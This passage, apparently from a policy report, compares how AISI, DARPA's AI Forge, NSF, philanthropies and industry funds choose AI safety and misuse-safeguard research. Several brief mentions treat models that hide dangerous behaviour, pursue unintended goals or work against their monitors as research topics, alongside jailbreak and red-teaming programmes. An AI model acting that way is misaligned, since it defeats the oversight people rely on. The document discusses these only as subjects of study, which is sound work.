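Applicants are poor judges of additionality because they have an incentive to claim that their work depends on the grant. AISI could instead ask rejected applicants a year later whether they had gone ahead. The guidance for the Systemic Safety Grants said that the organisers might choose some of the shortlist at random. If they did, the proposals that lost the draw should have been about as good as those that won, which would allow a fair comparison, and the share of losing proposals that found money elsewhere would be a rough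 estimate of p.

### Why alignment has the larger fund

The gap between £27 million for alignment and £5 million for misuse is only weak evidence that AISI considers alignment more important, because much of the £27 million comes from other funders. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the coalition also includes Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, charities, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. AISI's announcement doesn't state how much AISI itself contributed. The money OpenAI pledged for alignment was presumably never available for open-weight safeguards.

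AISI also spends money on misuse research in other ways. It has its own safeguards team and helped run the filtering experiments on language and protein models. There are good reasons to keep some of this research in-house, because testers may need confidential access to a company's classifiers or have to handle dangerous biology, whereas mathematicians working on alignment can usually work in the open.

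*The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that progress on alignment will also require researchers from many fields who may never have considered the subject. The first awards went partly to economists, including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Few companies would have an obvious place for such work in their product plans. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI made a similar argument for its contribution. The company wants outsiders to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working.

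Research that takes longer could also justify larger awards. AISI believes control methods will stop working reliably once models are capable enough, and a theory that might replace them could take years to develop. But in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI recommends 6 to 24 months for projects in general and only 4 to 6 months for those it funds directly. The longer projects therefore depend mostly on AISI's partners, and even two years is short for basic research.

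For this comparison, the most important argument against giving alignment so much funding is that it does little to prevent misuse. A model that follows its user's intentions will help a thief as readily as a locksmith unless it also has safeguards. AISI's *How to apply* page limits the Alignment Project to risks from misaligned systems, so a team working on tamper-resistant weights would have to seek funding elsewhere.

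Timing also matters, because people are already using models for fraud and hacking, and open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. A two-year project on alignment or unlearning may not help defenders during those two years, but cheap tests of existing safeguards could.

Additionality also counts against some alignment research. Companies have their own reasons to make models do what people ask, since an unreliable model is a poor product. Their contributions to the fund show that they will pay for at least some of this work. But the Alignment Project has no separate test for additionality. Its five criteria are relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity, and a proposal must meet all of them. Applicants must explain in their budgets why they need the money, but that is a weaker check than a separate test would be.

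Finally, distributing partners' money still takes up AISI's time. Its staff assessed over 800 proposals and then spent several weeks helping 101 applicants improve theirs. Some of those staff could have been looking for safeguards research to fund. We don't know whether companies and charities would have given as much to a coalition for open-weight safeguards, because AISI doesn't appear to have tried to form one.

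### A tester that awards grants

AISI's testing gives it information that would help any funder. Its red team often has access that academics can't get, so it knows which defences fail and sometimes why. AISI can turn a weakness into a research question before the weakness becomes public. Its research sponsors can also warn applicants that an idea has already failed, and AISI can use the results of a successful project in its next tests.

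The same arrangement gives a small group a lot of influence over the field. AISI keeps research sponsors off the Alignment Project's final panel to stop them favouring proposals they helped to write. But under its rules, sponsors also judge the expressions of interest, and about seven in eight applicants were eliminated at that stage, compared with about four in ten of the rest at the later stage. If AISI's staff share a blind spot, most of the proposals that might have corrected it would never reach the independent panel. AISI handled this better in the Systemic Safety Grants, where outside reviewers drew up the shortlist.

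AISI may also have to test safeguards that it helped to fund, which would give it a reason to want good results, much as a developer does. Researchers who hope for another grant may also be reluctant to criticise AISI's own tests. AISI could reduce both problems by paying an outside group to attack the safeguards it has funded and agreeing in advance to publish the group's findings.

Money from companies creates another conflict of interest, because AISI tests models made by OpenAI and Anthropic. The money gives AISI one more reason to stay on good terms with companies whose cooperation it already needs. OpenAI says that its contribution doesn't influence how the Alignment Project selects proposals. AISI's rules allow some funders to add their own scoring but don't specify which ones. None of this is evidence that a company has affected a test result.

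AISI needs that cooperation because it has no legal power to compel it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of how governments oversee AI, points out that ministers created AISI without legislation, and that it can't force a company to disclose information, change a model or delay a release. The paper also counts two changes to AISI's mandate in 15 months. Another could move the grants to different subjects, which is a risk for a university considering hiring people to work on open-weight safeguards for several years.

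## How other public funders and philanthropies choose

Defence and intelligence officials helped write the priorities for AI Forge, the newest public programme of this kind in the United States. Three bodies run it: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, the National Science Foundation (NSF), and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It aims to make AI dependable enough for national security work, so it focuses more on enemies who attack a government's models than on criminals who misuse a chatbot.

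### AI Forge's fifteen challenges

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out five research challenges in each of three subjects: interpretability (explaining why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping it within limits people set) and adversarial robustness (keeping it working under attack). The White House's AI Action Plan had already picked these subjects. The challenges come partly from a workshop in January 2026, where eight leading AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA says the participants reached a consensus, but it gives no scores and doesn't list what they turned down, so outsiders can't tell how close the choices were.

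The robustness challenges come closest to misuse safeguards. DARPA wants software that defends against attackers who probe a system repeatedly and change tactics as they learn. It would detect the probing by analysing patterns across many interactions, and respond in proportion to the risk. An AI company could use similar software to monitor its customers' accounts. DARPA also wants common measures of how systems perform under adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI left out of its leaderboard because of the expense.

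Some of AI Forge's terms are misleading, as some were in the expert survey. "Provenance" means a record of who or what built each part of an AI system, not a label on a picture. "Unlearning" means removing an attacker's planted data from a model that keeps learning while in use. The challenge on training data deals with sabotage, not with removing hazardous material such as virology papers. A reader who searched the document for these words could easily credit AI Forge with three misuse safeguards it doesn't cover.

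DARPA justifies spending public money on grounds of additionality, arguing that companies neglect these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". This is plausible for some of them, such as stopping a software agent from carrying secrets between networks with different levels of classification. But AI companies face adaptive attackers every day and pay to resist them, as OpenAI did with its 700,000 GPU hours of automated jailbreak searches. The companies at the workshop also had a reason to recommend research they wanted someone else to pay for.

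### One proposal per university

In the first cycle, an AI Forge project could cost up to $1.5 million over 12 months, excluding cloud computing, which teams budget for separately. The limit is more than five times the largest award from AISI's Challenge Fund. It would easily have covered an experiment like *Deep Ignorance*, but none of AI Forge's fifteen challenges is for research on filtering out dangerous knowledge.

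Each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle. If it submits several, only the first that follows the rules is reviewed, so much of the competition at a large university happens before the Governing Council sees any ideas. The council decides which teams to invite to a Pitch Day, then picks the winners, who later demonstrate their results to the council.

Only US universities and military academies can lead an AI Forge project, and lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Non-profits such as FAR.AI and SecureBio, which ran some of the most informative outside tests of commercial models, can join only as a university's partners. Foreign researchers can still use the results, because AI Forge expects teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences. In the second half of 2026, AI Forge's website listed 129 participating institutions but no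 active projects or published outcomes, so there may be no results to use yet.

DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. AI Forge's *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine for the second cycle, including two in a new subject, assurance, which covers how to verify a system's results and justify continued trust in it. Robustness benchmarks, which had their own challenge in the first cycle, do not appear in any of the nine headings. Frequent revision makes sense because attacks change quickly, but it is awkward for a university that hires a doctoral student for four years and can't know whether the student's subject will still be on the list after one.

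### Other American public money

NSF also has its own call on security, privacy and trust in cyberspace, solicitation 25-515. It provides about $60 million a year for around 75 awards, or $800,000 each on average, according to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities. Research awards go up to $1.2 million for as long as four years. Spread over four years, the largest award comes to $300,000 a year, a fifth of AI Forge's maximum, but it gives a team time to pursue an idea that fails at first.

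It is unclear how much of this money goes to work on AI misuse. One NSF project, whose abstract appears on FindGrants, aims to provide a standard way to evaluate the safety risks of language models, which is currently lacking. Those risks include people manipulating the models into producing harmful content. An earlier NSF call, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, was more specific to AI, but it was from 2023 and Granted AI found no evidence of a current round.

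CAISI's main job is to evaluate leading models. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports that CAISI will test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release and do related research. The newspaper links this to Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws apparently made the Trump administration rethink its hands-off policy. Like AISI, CAISI could use what it learns from testing to choose research problems, and its role in AI Forge gives it a way to do so. The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

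CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also convenes a consortium that has had more than 280 members, including companies and universities. One of its six task groups works on chemical and biological security, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST hasn't published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so a funder would learn little from it so far.

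### The $11 million pledge for synthetic content

In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its ten founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Ahead of the meeting, governments and charities pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fake recordings and AI-generated sexual images of children. NIST's fact sheet on the meeting (2024) lists the donors:

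| Donor | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| USAID, the US foreign aid agency | $3.8 million in one fiscal year | Safe AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Scholarship that fits the Network's research agenda |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | Detecting, preventing and reducing the risks |
| CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | A$2.2 million ($1.42 million) a year | Identifying and reducing the risks |
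| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | Safeguards in the design, use and evaluation of models |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | Support for the research agenda |

The pledges total about $11.3 million, counting each annual commitment only once. Counting all four years of South Korea's money would raise the total to $16.7 million and make South Korea by far the largest donor. The $11.3 million includes all of USAID's contribution, a third of the total, although that money was for much broader work on AI abroad.

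The Network asked for research on how secure existing watermarks and provenance records are, on new ways to trace content, and on safeguards that stop models from producing harmful content. Its *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* lists Australia, Canada, France and the European Commission among those that will refer to the agenda when planning their own work. Canada and the Commission were not among the donors, but the Commission has a use for the research because it has to help companies comply with the EU's marking duty.

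The American part of the plan soon lost its political support. Time reported during the meeting that nobody knew what Donald Trump's election would mean for the US institute. NIST's call to researchers, *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content*, cited the 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked two months after the meeting. His administration closed USAID in 2025.

The AI Safety Fund invited proposals on synthetic content, but the subject does not appear in any of the 11 project titles the fund announced in December 2025. South Korea's funding should continue until about 2028 if the government keeps to its plan. How much the donors have paid is unclear, and the total is hard to check because each made a separate commitment. A joint list of projects and payments would have been more useful than the joint announcement.

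### Philanthropies and the model's own behaviour

In 2025, the American funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025) marks its favourite areas with a star and areas where proposals face a high bar with a dagger. Jailbreaks have a star, while unlearning and monitoring a model's activations have neither mark.

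The star on jailbreaks helps misuse research less than it appears to, because Open Philanthropy wants to know how well developers can instil rules in a model. It cares more about inputs that set off bad behaviour by accident than about instructions from an attacker, which it describes as a preference for "safety" over "security". It is also more interested in cases where the model competently pursues a harmful goal than in cases where it makes a mistake, because it expects mistakes to become rarer as companies improve their models. This resembles an additionality test, since it steers grants away from problems that commercial progress may solve.

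Another starred area, alternatives to adversarial training, excludes filters and monitors placed around a model because Open Philanthropy worries that attackers, or the model itself, could get past them. A team with a better version of Anthropic's separate classifiers would therefore not qualify in this area, even though those classifiers stopped far more attacks than refusal training did in Anthropic's own tests. The rule makes more sense for a funder whose main concern is a model that might one day work against its monitors.

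Open Philanthropy follows the evidence on unlearning closely. It says that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove information. Applicants have to evaluate a method against someone who has the model's weights but not the information the method is meant to remove, preferably with Deeb and Roger's test of retraining the model on some facts and asking about others. One suggested project is to apply this test to methods that Deeb and Roger didn't cover, including TAR. A paper that reported only a low score on WMDP would not meet this condition. The condition seems a simple way for a funder to avoid paying for methods that merely hide knowledge.

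Open Philanthropy was also interested in probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, but knew of no case where they had been useful for realistic oversight. It wanted applicants to compare probes with strong alternatives, and noted that a probe weaker than those alternatives might still help when combined with another monitor. By December 2025, Anthropic was running such a combination on real traffic at its own expense. A grant for the same engineering would probably have added little, though a grant to test probes independently could still be useful.

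Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, concentrates even more on models' own behaviour. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) draws on advice from academia, industry and non-profits. Its priorities are to understand why models learn goals their developers didn't intend, to find tests and remedies that still work in new situations, and to oversee systems that are more capable than their supervisors or that interact with one another.

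Some of the agenda's questions about testing apply equally to misuse. One is how an evaluation can remain valid once developers optimise for it, which is the problem with FAR.AI's fixed collection of attacks. Another is how to estimate the chance of a rare failure that may never turn up in a limited test. Anthropic had this difficulty when its bounty hunters found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Researchers can propose questions that aren't in the agenda if they clearly serve the same scientific aims, so a good statistician could probably propose a project on safeguards that qualifies.

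### What AI companies pay for together

The AI Safety Fund combines money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with donations from philanthropies, including Schmidt Sciences. The Frontier Model Forum began managing the fund itself after the previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it would close. In the December 2025 round, the fund chose 11 recipients from more than 100 proposals and gave them over $5 million in total, an average of at least $450,000 each.

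Judging by their titles, seven of the projects measure what models can do or how well they resist attack. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, Faculty AI is automating red-teaming for biological risks, and FAR.AI is measuring what it calls the "safety-adversary gap" in language models. The California Institute of Technology's project is instead a system for detecting dangerous proteins that mimic others. None of the titles suggests a new data filter, unlearning method or watermark.

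This division of labour is reasonable for the companies. Each can build safeguards for its own products, but a test is more credible when an outsider runs it, and all four companies can use the result. One of the fund's original aims was to support independent, standardised evaluations. But tests alone don't prevent misuse, and a developer of open-weight models may have no safeguards team like Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

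The fund is also small, at a little over $10 million in total. This was not its first group of grantees, so probably less than half is left. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that deal with urgent bottlenecks.

### Which safeguards each funder names

The table compares the funders' published priorities or, for the AI Safety Fund, its awards. A blank means there was no clear basis for an entry, not that the funder would reject a proposal.

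| Safeguard | AI Forge, first cycle | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | AI Safety Fund, December 2025 | Safety institutes' joint agenda, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data | | | | | |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | | Yes, unmarked | | | |
| Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks | Defences against adaptive attackers | Starred | Methods that hold up under adversarial pressure | | Safeguards against generating harmful content |
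| Classifiers and probes | | Probes, unmarked | | | |
| Vetted access | | | | | |
| Monitoring over many interactions | Detection of repeated probing | | | | |
| Watermarks and provenance records | | | | Invited proposals, but no award title mentions it | Main subject |
| Tests and evaluations | Benchmarks for robustness | Whether models can hide dangerous behaviour | A science of evaluation | Seven of 11 awards | |

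AISI clearly names data filtering, but no funder in the table does. This is the most surprising of the empty rows, because the 2026 Singapore Consensus lists data filtering among its priorities. The cost of training models from scratch may be one practical reason, though AI Forge could afford it.

Vetted access is easier to explain, because providers control the application process and hold the records. Yet a useful study needn't cost much, and a grant of £100,000 would probably pay for much of it. With a provider's permission, testers could apply under false identities and count how many applications were approved, much as security firms test whether a stranger can talk their way into an office. The main obstacle is that the provider might not want anyone to publish the results.

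### How mandates shape the lists

Most of these differences follow from each funder's job. A defence agency has to use AI systems while enemies try to deceive or disable them, so it pays for robustness. A science foundation exists to advance knowledge and can fund a team for several years. EU regulators have to enforce a marking requirement, so they need watermarks that work. AI companies want tests whose results their customers and governments will believe. The two philanthropies can work on dangers that may be years away, and they have chosen to focus on models that pursue goals of their own.

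A good idea can go unfunded when no funder has both a mandate that covers it and grants large enough to support it. Suppose a university team has a new way to make open-weight models resist tampering. AI Forge has no challenge on this topic, and the AI Safety Fund has mostly paid for measurement. Open Philanthropy's unlearning area would suit the method only if it removes knowledge from the model, rather than leaving it in place and making fine-tuning harder. Schmidt Sciences might accept the idea if the team presented it as a general question about what training changes inside a model. AISI's Challenge Fund is the closest match, but its largest award would pay for little more than one researcher and some computing.

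The team could rewrite its proposal to fit one of the larger calls, as many applicants do, but this changes the research. A method designed to appeal to a defence council may end up protecting a model that nobody can fine-tune anyway, because it runs on a secure military network.

### The Columbia Convening's objection

On 19 November 2024, the day before the safety institutes met in San Francisco, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in the same city to discuss safety and open models. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting agenda, which would give more people a say in what counts as safe and put more weight on decentralisation, pluralism, and cultural and linguistic differences.

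They mainly object that debates about open models focus on people with bad intentions. In their view, many of today's most pressing harms come from casual abuse or from well-meaning organisations that use a system for something it can't do. One example is a transcription tool that inserted invented medical treatments into patients' records. They also argue that lists of harms probably over-represent the views of the companies that build AI. Narrow remedies such as content filters, they add, appeal to developers partly because they require no major change to how developers build models.

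François and colleagues propose five lines of research: ways for affected communities to shape safety systems, classifiers that developers can adapt to different settings and media, shared safety tools for open models, safeguards for software agents, and a search for harms that current lists omit. The classifiers, for example, would decentralise rule-writing. Anthropic writes one list of rules for all of Claude's users, but with an open, adjustable classifier, a school in Kenya and a hospital in Brazil could each write their own.

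The most practical part of their work is an inventory of tools and gaps. Most content filters they reviewed handled English text for chatbots. They found no open benchmark for child safety. The usual filters for sexual images of children compare a file with a database of known images, so they miss newly generated ones. These are specific problems that a small grant could address, and the focus on English resembles the gap in *Deep Ignorance*. But funding isn't the only obstacle. Laws on possessing sexual images of children make it hard to share the data needed to build a better filter, and only governments can change those laws.

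The convening openly set aside attacks by skilled and determined opponents, for the sensible reason that most developers who use open models worry about ordinary failures first. But an unskilled user can download an image generator that a skilled user has already altered, so a research programme limited to unskilled users would leave out the alteration that makes their misuse possible.

François and colleagues support openness by analogy with computer security, where experts generally believe that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. The analogy is fair for hacking, because defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws, but biology has no equivalent of a software update that protects everyone within a week. Some of the paper's co-authors work for Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which have a commercial interest in open models. The meeting of 45 specialists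 was not very representative of the communities it was meant to include, although it brought in groups that AI Forge's workshop apparently left out.

### The case for letting security agencies choose

Defenders of a security-led approach can point out that some harms are so severe that a funder should deal with them first, even if they are unlikely. Intelligence agencies may also know which groups are trying to build a weapon and what is holding them back. A public consultation can't draw on such information, and a list of priorities based on published cases would give too much weight to the kinds of attackers who get caught.

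Kraprayoon (2025) adds an economic argument in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. He argues that businesses and governments need confidence that AI is reliable and secure before they can benefit from it fully, and that this confidence requires research on urgent problems such as the security of AI hardware. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues likewise wanted governments to pay for large programmes on hardware and model-weight security, which few charities could afford.

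The two groups agree on more than their language suggests. François and colleagues want developers to document where every component of a system came from, and one of AI Forge's challenges covers nearly the same task. Both hold that a system is safe only for a particular use, but they disagree about what that use should be. François and colleagues list military targeting among the harms that safety research neglects, while AI Forge exists partly to make AI dependable enough for "warfighting functions".

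Access to secret information is also a better reason for letting security agencies choose some priorities than for letting them choose all of them. They probably know more than anyone else about state hackers and biological weapons, but they have no such advantage with romance scams or sexual deepfakes, where banks, police forces, schools and victims see the harm first. A funder could let different groups set the priorities for different harms, and publish the subjects it rejected along with those it chose. AI Forge could publish its rejected subjects at its next six-monthly revision without revealing anything secret, because its list of challenges is already public.
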